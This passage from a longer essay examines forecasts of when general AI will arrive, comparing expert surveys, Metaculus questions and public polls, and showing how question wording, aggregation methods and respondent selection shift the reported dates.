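The best reply to all these arguments is that developers have supplied other abilities that people had called missing, without needing a new kind of system. On the Hendrycks definition, GPT-4 scored zero out of ten for reasoning about unfamiliar problems in 2023 and GPT-5 scored seven in 2025, after companies had used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. Models have also improved at sustained work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of task that its models could complete rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Karpathy changed his mind towards the end of that period.

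These cases are good evidence against the claim that language models are by nature unable to improve at certain things, but weaker evidence that every gap will close the same way. For example, GPT-5 still scored zero for storing long-term memories.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sees a "very good chance" of general AI within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions compressed*. Yet he accepts most of the critics' list. He says general AI still requires several major advances, including continual learning, long-term planning, better memory and greater consistency, and he agrees that scaling brings somewhat smaller gains than it once did.

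It is hard to estimate how long such advances take, but Karpathy's career offers a rough guide. He told Patel that in about fifteen years he had seen two or three shifts that changed the whole field, or one every five to eight years. If general AI needs one more, that rate is compatible with Hassabis's forecast. If it needs two, and the second can't begin until the first is done, the intermediate stage would last another ten to fifteen years. Advances could come faster now that far more people are working on them with far more money, and a single advance might supply several of the missing abilities.

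## What expert surveys find, and how wording changes the answer

The forecasts so far come from a few prominent people, many of whom would gain if their forecasts came true. Surveys reach hundreds or thousands of less famous specialists, who typically expect general AI later than company leaders do. But their answers depend heavily on how the survey describes the milestone. The date by which they give it a 50% chance of arriving has ranged from the 2020s to the twenty-second century.

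### From half of all tasks to all of them

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee came closest to asking about intermediate AI in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). In the summer of 2018, they asked people at three AI conferences what share of the tasks that humans are paid to do AI could feasibly automate. The median answer was 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten, so AI would reach 50% between 2023 and 2028. Median respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to automate 90% of tasks by 2043 and 99% of tasks by 2068. Going from 90% to 99% would therefore take 25 years, as long as going from the 2018 level to 90%. Together, these answers imply a gap of about four decades between when AI could automate half of paid tasks and when it could automate nearly all of them.

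*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013. The survey was sent to people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. Of 549 people contacted, 170 replied. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI could meet this fairly low bar while failing at a large minority of professions. The groups' median dates for a 50% chance of such AI ranged from 2040 to 2050.

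The AI Impacts surveys use the same term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for something much harder. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third of these surveys, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. The survey defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to ignore tasks such as jury service where being human matters in itself. The combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. In the repeat survey, the date for a 50% chance moved to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

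The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same experts repeatedly, along with superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy on earlier forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In that wave AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

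- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 on the same assumption. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These last two figures are approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers.

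The same panelists expected much faster progress in programming. The median expert expected AI to be able to complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with an 80% success rate, by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. The experts' median forecast for AGI was about twenty years later than their median forecast for this programming ability.

The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026 and got far more optimistic answers. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. These add up to 66%, so the median answer is three to five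 years. The sample is small, and the less demanding definition could also explain much of the difference from LEAP.

Some survey questions are about methods rather than dates. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported that 76% of the 475 people it surveyed thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. Someone might doubt that larger models alone will suffice and still think that a combination of existing methods could, so the gap between 76% and 52.4% doesn't show that researchers changed their minds. Neither result implies a date, since a breakthrough could come next year.

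For the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters, and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They gave respondents three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the *slow* scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the *moderate* scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the *rapid* scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The first two describe intermediate AI, and the third is close to general AI.

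On average, economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. Superforecasters gave 45.0% to slow and 12.6% to rapid. If these figures are probabilities, which is debatable, economists see an 86% chance of slow or moderate progress, which would leave AI still intermediate in 2030. They also doubt that rapid progress would soon transform the economy. In that scenario, the median economist expects the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI specialist expects 5.3%. Both are far below the 19% a year that Christiano's four-year doubling would require.

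The table lists the milestones in rough order of difficulty. The order is partly a matter of judgment, because LEAP leaves out physical work but sets a high standard for everything else.

| What AI has to do | Survey | Date for a 50% chance, or other result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of paid human tasks | Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | between 2023 and 2028 |
| A wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as an educated person | Cybernews, 2026, in Playtech | median answer three to five years away |
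| Most professions, as well as a typical person | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2040 to 2050 |
| 90% of paid human tasks | Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 2043 |
| Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people | Karger and colleagues, 2025–26 | economists give it 14.0% by 2030 |
| Nearly all non-physical work, better than the 90th percentile | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 2050 for experts, if it happens before 2100 |
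| 99% of paid human tasks | Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 2068 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply (HLMI) | Grace and colleagues, 2023; Portfolio, 2024 | 2047; 2042 |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Grace and colleagues, 2023; Portfolio, 2024 | 2116; 2098 |

The dates in the table don't always get later as the tasks get harder. "Every task" comes more than twenty years before "99% of tasks". Some of that is due to timing, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out after the 2018 survey. But the same problem appears within the 2023 survey, where the date for AI solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics was 2050, three years after the date for doing every task.

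### Giving a year or giving a probability

In the AI Impacts surveys, half the respondents get *fixed probabilities* and estimate how many years it will take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half get *fixed years* and estimate the chance that the milestone will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years. Someone with a settled view of the future should be able to give consistent answers in either form.

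Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023. These are the medians, before any curve-fitting or averaging:

| Form of question | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
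| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for the years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. Those who were given the years and asked for probabilities gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. Grace and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, which put the 50% point at 17 years (2040) for the first group and 34 years (2057) for the second. The widely cited 2047 estimate comes from giving both groups equal weight. Using only one form of the question would have made it seven years earlier or ten years later.

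Nobody knows which form of the question gives more accurate answers. The difference may arise because the numbers in the question serve as hints. Someone who sees a list of 10, 20 and 40 years may take this as the range of sensible dates and spread the probability across it, while someone asked to name a year gets no such hint. The same pattern appears for individual occupations. The median view among people asked about fixed years was that there were even odds AI could replace retail salespeople by 2043, while about 85% of people asked about fixed probabilities gave an earlier date.

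The surveys are more reliable as a record of change, because AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined date moved 13 years earlier. The wording can't account for this change, even though it is smaller than the 17-year gap between the two forms of the question in 2023, because both surveys used both forms. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the 2022 survey's combined figure of 37 years.

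### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues also asked about *full automation of labour*, the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so a world in which machines can do every task should be one in which they can do every occupation, or very nearly. Yet in every AI Impacts survey for which both figures are available, full automation comes more than fifty years later:

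| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes HLMI as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is Müller and Bostrom's definition, but the researchers surveyed in 2023 were given the one that covers every task. The review's description makes the 69-year gap in the 2023 results seem easier to explain than it is, because carrying out most professions would be much easier than automating every occupation.

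Differences between the two groups of respondents can't explain the gap either, because the organisers assigned the questions at random. The question about tasks had 1,714 respondents, and the one about occupations had 774. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities.

One possible explanation is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who feared a war or a ban on AI research might therefore give a later date for occupations. Among people asked about fixed years, the median chance was 50% for every task within 40 years and 10% for every occupation within 50 years. But disruption alone could turn 50% into 10% only if it had about an 80% chance of happening and prevented automation whenever it did.

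The earlier questions may also have influenced the later ones. Before the question about full automation, respondents gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. They therefore had in mind a specific job that seemed hard to automate, whereas "every task" is abstract and easy to agree to. They most often named computer and mathematical jobs, followed by jobs in the sciences, so many apparently thought that work like their own would be among the last to be automated.

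People may also have read the two questions differently. "Occupation" may suggest physical work more than "task" does. It may also have led some people to estimate when employers would replace their staff, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. An experiment could separate some of these explanations by asking a random half of respondents about surgeons and truck drivers before asking them about every task. If their dates for HLMI were decades later than the other half's, the order of the questions would largely explain the difference between the original answers.

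The way the organisers combine the answers makes the date for full automation especially unstable. 2116 is the year in which the average of everyone's probabilities reaches 50%, not the middle respondent's answer. If five of ten respondents are sure that full automation will come by 2080, and the other five are sure that it won't come before 2300, the average reaches 50% in 2080. If one person then moves from the first group to the second, the average stays at 40% until at least 2300, which delays the date by at least 220 years.

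The real answers look somewhat like this. Adamczewski found that the probabilities respondents gave for full automation by 2080 and by 2100 form one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. In his reconstruction of the original method, the combined probability reaches 50% in 2110 and 80% in 2843. A shift like the one from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey could therefore reflect a fairly small change in opinion. But averaging doesn't fully explain the gap between the two questions, since the median respondents in the raw data also gave a 50% chance within 20 years for tasks and within 70 years for occupations.

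Adamczewski suggests combining the answers to both questions by taking the median at each date. This gives a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining them prevents people from quoting only the date that suits them, and he found that the HLMI date had received far more attention than the other. But if respondents had two different events in mind, 2073 isn't a forecast of either one. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement.

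He also recommends showing how much experts disagree. In his combined figures, a quarter of experts gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Respondents didn't seem fully aware of this disagreement. When asked in the 2023 survey how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

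### LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

Wording can also change what a number means. In its first wave, in summer 2025, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 in much the same terms as Karger and colleagues later did. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. When the institute published the results that November, it reported the answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

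Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that respondents had predicted shares of a vote, not given probabilities. The same predicted share can go with very different beliefs about which scenario will win:

| What a respondent believes about the vote in 2030 | Average share for "rapid" | Chance that "rapid" wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 23% of panelists will choose "rapid", and most will choose "moderate" | 23% | 0% |
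| There is a 25% chance that 92% choose "rapid" and a 75% chance that nobody does | 23% | 25% |
| There is a 60% chance that "rapid" wins narrowly with 38%, and a 40% chance that it gets 0.5% | 23% | 60% |

The second respondent might not even answer 23%, because the question asked what percentage of panelists would choose the scenario, and this respondent thinks the most likely percentage is zero. A predicted share equals a probability only if the panelists would be unanimous whatever happened and respondents reported the average of the outcomes they considered possible. Neither condition is likely to hold with descriptions this detailed, because AI in 2030 may match the rapid scenario in programming and the slow one in housework.

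The institute accepted the point and changed its report in early December. The new wording, recorded in a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), is that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI in 2030 most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The experts' answers did not change, but the result is now presented as a prediction about panelists, so it does not measure how likely experts thought rapid progress was.

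Asking in this indirect way has two advantages. No fact in 2030 will settle which scenario came true, but a vote will produce a definite result, so the institute can check predictions against it and reward accurate ones. A commenter on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* adds that researchers often ask people what others will say because this can produce more honest answers. The institute could keep both advantages by asking instead for the probability that "rapid" will get more votes than either of the other two scenarios.

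A separate objection is that even the slow scenario assumes a good deal of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected AI to stall in 2025 had no better option. A LEAP researcher replied that respondents were choosing the best match, not an exact description. Someone expecting a stall would therefore choose the slow scenario, so the 28% covers everything from modest progress to none at all.

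The Chicago working paper has the same ambiguity. Karger and colleagues asked respondents which scenario a panel of experts would judge to be the best match, but they report the answers as probabilities. That is correct if respondents imagined the panel reaching a single verdict, but if they imagined a split vote, the economists' 14.0% for rapid progress is a vote share, like LEAP's 23%. The researchers checked that each person's three numbers added up to 100%, but vote shares also add up to 100%, so the check doesn't show which interpretation respondents used.

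### Who gets asked and who answers

AI Impacts chooses its respondents by where they publish. In 2023 its researchers looked for the email address of everyone who had published the year before at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They reached 18,459 working addresses, and 15% replied. In 2024 they wrote to 19,874 addresses, and 10% replied. After removing people they had invited by mistake, they had 1,580 respondents. This method makes it hard for the organisers to favour people who share their views. But the leading AI companies publish less and less at these venues, so the survey probably includes too few of the people who build the most advanced models.

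So few people replied that the result could have been different if those who didn't reply held different views. Grace writes in *FAQ*, a response to critics of the survey, that to reduce this risk the organisers offered each participant $50, sent repeated reminders and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". They also looked up details of many people who hadn't replied. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to reply, and those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. A more balanced sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date than 2047. Respondents' citation counts and years in the field made no significant difference.

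Recruiting at a conference can have a stronger effect, since people choose conferences that match their interests. In Gruetzemacher's survey, attendees of a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than attendees of the two broader conferences. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date was 2040 among people from conferences on general AI and 2050 among the most cited authors.

Surveys also differ in which professions they count as experts. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025 were 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Fewer than a quarter were computer scientists, so LEAP's 2050 and AI Impacts' 2042 come from quite different groups as well as different questions. LEAP's respondents spend longer on their answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025)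 gives a median of 44 minutes per survey in the first three waves, and participants explain their reasoning in writing.

Karger and colleagues asked for much more time, about eight hours on average, and paid experts $100 an hour. Of the 4,866 experts they contacted, 147 (3%) finished. The economists who finished were younger, less often cited and more often European than those invited. The researchers gave more weight to respondents from underrepresented regions and experience levels, which made little difference to most results. But weighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured, and an economist who spends a working day forecasting the effects of AI may well find the subject more important than one who declines.

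Superforecasters have earned their title mainly by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or by doing very well on a public forecasting site. Those contests were about geopolitics, so the title doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting AI. Superforecasters also don't consistently expect slower progress than specialists. In LEAP's 2026 wave, they gave slightly earlier dates than the experts for AGI and for day-long programming tasks. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would advance as far in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. Specialists in forecasting AI gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%.

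Differences within each group are usually larger than differences between groups. Among the AI specialists in the Chicago study, the middle half of answers for the slow scenario ran from 16.5% to 60%, while the averages for economists and superforecasters were less than seven points apart. In 2025, LEAP's experts were also divided over whether, by 2040, AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

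## The forecast date for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus

Since January 2020, Metaculus has asked when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass four specified tests. People can change their forecasts on any day, whereas AI Impacts took almost two years to publish its December 2024 survey. Metaculus scores the forecasts once the outcome is clear. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus's combined forecast from about 1,800 people had a median of 3 September 2027.

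### From many curves to one date

Each forecaster spreads 100% probability over the possible dates, and Metaculus combines these forecasts using a median that gives recent ones more weight. Suppose three people put the chance of weakly general AI by the end of 2027 at 10%, 40% and 90%. With equal weights, the median is 40%. If the first two forecasts are years old and the third is from today, the third might have more than half the weight, which would make the median 90%. A fairly small number of active users can therefore move the forecast date quickly.

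The range beside the headline date runs from the date by which the combined forecast gives a 25% chance to the date by which it gives a 75% chance. In October, the range was 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The lower date had already passed, so the forecast gave at least a 25% chance that a qualifying system was already public. Some of that 25% may come from people who haven't updated old forecasts. But a past date also makes sense under the rules, because if the judges accept a system later, they use the date when someone first publicly described it and what it could do.

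Unlike LEAP's 2050, this median doesn't assume that the event happens this century. In August 2025 the combined forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a 2.3% chance that it would come after 2200. But the median implicitly assumes that Metaculus will be able to tell whether the criteria have been met. If Metaculus can't tell, it resolves the question as "Ambiguous" and scores nobody, so forecasters have no reason to allow for that outcome.

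### The four tests

The original version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called the system an AGI and described all four tests as easy for a typical college-educated person.

Two of the requirements are probably no obstacle now. The system must score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun whose meaning is clear only to someone who understands the situation. For example, in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" must mean the trophy. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023 on WinoGrande, the set that the question gives as an example, so the much stronger models of 2026 should pass.

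The system must also match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, when given images of the exam pages. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose problems are far beyond school mathematics. The original question also limited the training data to fewer than ten SAT exams, which would be hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the web. Metaculus has since dropped that limit, so summaries based on the old text make the test sound harder than it is.

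It is less certain that AI could pass the video game test. The system must learn Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game, from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. On Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), the median forecast of 62 forecasters in November 2025 was that AI would learn the game in under half an hour by April 2026. Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC Prize suggest that it could work out what to do, but those games were turn-based, and Montezuma's Revenge needs good timing. Guides to the game may also have been in a model's training data, and the criteria don't make clear whether using them would count as learning from the screen.

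The last test is a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest for chatbots. A 2023 essay, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, explains that in each of the final's four rounds, a judge spent 25 minutes questioning one bot and one human. A bot that fooled two of the four judges would win silver. According to the essay, this is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only one with an opponent, who can look for a weak point and keep pressing on it. Metaculus's administrators have said they expect an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges.

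GPT-4.5's success at passing for human in 2025 is therefore encouraging but not enough, because its conversations with the judges lasted only five minutes. A more capable model may not do better. Steve Worswick, whose bot Mitsuku won the lesser bronze prize in 2018, pointed out that a bot that knows the exact population of Norway seems less human than one that has no idea. A developer would have to train or instruct the model to hide what it knows, which would not make it more useful to most customers.

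Chance also affects the result. If a bot imitated people perfectly, each judge could only guess, and the bot would fool at least two of the four, enough for silver, about 69% of the time. Yet the question requires a system that can pass "reliably".

A single system must pass all four tests and be integrated enough to explain its exam answers and report on its progress in the game. This rules out a bundle of specialised programs. It is less clear whether a language model would qualify if it wrote a separate program to play the game, as Astra did for a maze in ARC-AGI-3.

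The Turing test is the most likely reason the question was still open in October 2026, partly because the contest for it, the Loebner Prize, no longer exists. The contest dropped its judges in 2019 and then closed. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, resolved as Ambiguous. The question on weakly general AI could avoid that outcome because it accepts any comparable test, and even a "confident credible statement" from the developers might be enough. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The page names the author only as Anthony, presumably Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus whose definition of "full" AGI is far stricter than these four tests.

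Another option is a regular test, which *Annual AGI Benchmarking Event* proposes. A commenter on the proposal agreed that the test would make Metaculus forecasts easier to resolve but worried that companies would compete for high scores and speed up AI progress.

### The stricter question

In August 2020 Metaculus added Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which sets harder tests. According to the text in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a single system must:

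- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio
- control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from human-readable instructions
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions from many fields, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues
- solve interview-level programming problems, with at least 90% right on the first try

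These tests need only be possible for "at least some humans", rather than easy for a typical graduate. This question is more lenient in one respect, because a single well-designed demonstration is enough for the Turing test and for the robot.

Because one of the tests involves a model car, this question could stay open for lack of a good enough robot even if a system counted as general under both the Hendrycks definition and the Levels of AGI grid. On the other hand, a system could pass all the tests without continual learning.

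### Why the dates moved

The table gives the medians for both questions, with the 25% to 75% range where available. The two figures for August 2025 are about three weeks apart.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Gap between medians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | July 2032 (November 2027 to December 2041) | 63 months |
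| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) | 68 months |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) | 56 months |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 50 months |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) | 38 months |

The Metaculus median had been even earlier, 18 October 2025, when someone opened the question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* on the betting market Manifold.

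Much of the delay up to July 2026 could come from time passing rather than from growing pessimism about AI. The August 2025 forecast put about a third of its probability before 20 June 2026. Someone who had held exactly that forecast and was sure by June that no system had qualified would have to drop that third and rescale the rest, which would move their median to about spring 2029. The Metaculus median on 20 June 2026 was about a year earlier than that, so forecasters had probably come to expect faster progress even though the forecast date had moved later.

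Expert opinion also changed during this period. The podcaster Rob Wiblin recorded a video on why so many experts had longer timelines than a year before, but by the time he published it, opinion had shifted back. These changes can't explain why the Metaculus date was still moving later in July 2026.

Between August 2025 and June 2026, the median date for weakly general AI slipped by 14 months, and the date for the stricter milestone by only seven. Doubt about the Turing test might explain the difference. A forecaster could believe that existing models would pass with some preparation and still expect to wait years for anyone to organise the contest, which would delay weakly general AI more than the stricter milestone. But the passage of time also moves the nearer date more, because more of its probability falls in the months that have gone by. The medians alone can't separate the two causes.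 The backdating rule also makes it unclear which date forecasters should predict. If someone tested a 2026 model in 2029, the answer might be 2026, when the model came out, or 2029, when people first learned that it could pass.

Between late July and late October 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved almost a year earlier, and the date for the stricter question moved about two years earlier. A more lenient reading of the Loebner rule would have affected only the first date, so broader AI news is a better explanation, and the obvious candidate is the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. In October, Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened and found that almost everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress, so forecasters had good reason to revise their dates.

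### The title and the criteria

Many people quote these medians as the date of AGI, and critics suspect that many forecasters also treat the question as being about AGI. On this view, forecasters see "general AI" in the title and answer from their sense of how fast AI is moving, with little regard for criteria such as the Loebner Prize and Montezuma's Revenge.

The response to Astra partly supports this. OpenAI promoted the model for its work in science, programming and cybersecurity, none of which shows that it could pass for human under expert questioning. If the question is still open because of the Turing test, the launch shouldn't have moved the date much. A defender could answer that a model so good at unfamiliar games is more likely to master the Atari game, and that talk of an "AGI era" makes it more likely that someone will run the Turing test.

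Metaculus also lets users list and vote on "key factors" that might change the date. In October 2025, the top five for weakly general AI included a war over Taiwan, delays in connecting data centres to the grid, and a joke about an AI going to art school in Vienna. None of the five mentioned any of the four tests. This is only weak evidence about what forecasters consider, since people may vote on jokes without using them in their forecasts.

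Some people do read the criteria. On the Manifold market, one trader bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because the criteria include Montezuma's Revenge and require a single system to do everything. Metaculus compares its criteria to a legal contract, and scoring gives forecasters a reason to follow them. But the reward for careful reading may be years away, and until then someone who answers from general impressions can look just as good.

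Critics also say the criteria are poor, because a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to replace an office worker. Defenders reply that a single system that passed such different tests, without special training for each, could almost certainly do much else. That reply depends on how strictly the judges treat special training. A company might satisfy the wording by preparing a model for exactly these four tests, which would prove little about the model's generality.

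### What the gap implies

In October 2026 the median dates for the two questions were 38 months apart. That gap doesn't measure the whole intermediate stage, which had already begun by most definitions in use. If the stage began with GPT-3 in 2020 and ends when the stricter question's criteria are met, it would last about ten years on the median forecast of November 2030.

The 38-month gap is only a rough estimate of the time between the two milestones. The difference between two medians is generally not the median difference, and the people who answered one question may not have answered the other. The dates by which the forecasts reach 25% are only 18 months apart, while the dates by which they reach 75% are almost seven years apart. If the people who expect an early date for one milestone also expect an early date for the other, they foresee a much shorter wait between the two than people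 who expect late dates. The stricter question could also resolve before the easier one if nobody runs a Loebner-style test.

Metaculus also asks how long superintelligence will take to arrive after weakly general AI. In October 2026, the median of 357 forecasters was 28.1 months, and the middle half of the forecast ran from about eight months to almost ten years. Adding 28 months to the median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. A year earlier, this discrepancy was nearly three years.

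A superintelligence that had never assembled a model car could in principle arrive first, but it would presumably learn quickly. More likely, the people who choose to answer a question about superintelligence expect faster progress than the much larger group that answers the other two. The smallest group expects even faster progress. An October 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) lists a related question on how long AGI will take to arrive after an AI passes the silver Turing test, and the median of 41 forecasters was 16 months. Asking the same people for both dates and the interval between them would show how much of the disagreement comes from who answers.

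## What the public expects

Most people who answer public polls about AI don't follow the subject closely. In March 2026, 14% of Americans said they knew "a great deal" about AI, while 53% said "just some" or "hardly anything", up from 51% a year earlier (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

Only a few polls ask the public when AI will reach a given level of ability. Many more ask how people feel about AI, such as whether it worries them or is developing too fast. Those polls make more headlines, but they don't measure when people expect AI to reach any level of ability.

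### Asking for a date

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for a study they published the next year. They defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than today's median human, and asked how likely such machines were to exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median respondent gave a 54% chance by 2028.

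GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* notes that AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected it much later than the public did. The 195 people in Zhang and Dafoe's sample with degrees in computer science or engineering gave somewhat later dates than the other respondents but earlier ones than the researchers, so a technical education seems to account for only part of the difference.

The two surveys also used different definitions: the researchers' version required machines to do *every* task. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained the gap, partly because the gap seemed too large. That argument is less convincing because the 2016 researchers' dates for "every task" and "every occupation" were 77 years apart.

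The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI and other minds, surveyed 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023 as part of its series on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). It asked them when AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence would emerge, without defining the terms (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). The median answers were two years for AGI and five years for each of the others, according to the institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*.

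Those dates were very early for the time. In December 2023, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in March 2026 and the stricter "general AI system" in August 2032. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in October 2023 put high-level machine intelligence 24 years away.

Respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI, although most technical definitions make AGI at least human-level. People unfamiliar with the term might have taken "general" to mean "useful for many things", which described ChatGPT fairly well in 2023. If so, the two-year answer for AGI was closer to a forecast of intermediate AI than of general AI. The identical medians for human-level AI and superintelligence may mean that people expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI almost immediately, or that they saw little difference between the terms.

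Other polling has produced later dates. In a US survey by the research company Public First, 55% expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s, which suggests a median in the mid or late 2030s. The figure was 56% a year earlier. Awareness of ChatGPT, the best-known example of intermediate AI, nearly doubled between the two surveys, so hearing about it apparently did little to change people's expectations.

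### Asking whether AI will surpass people

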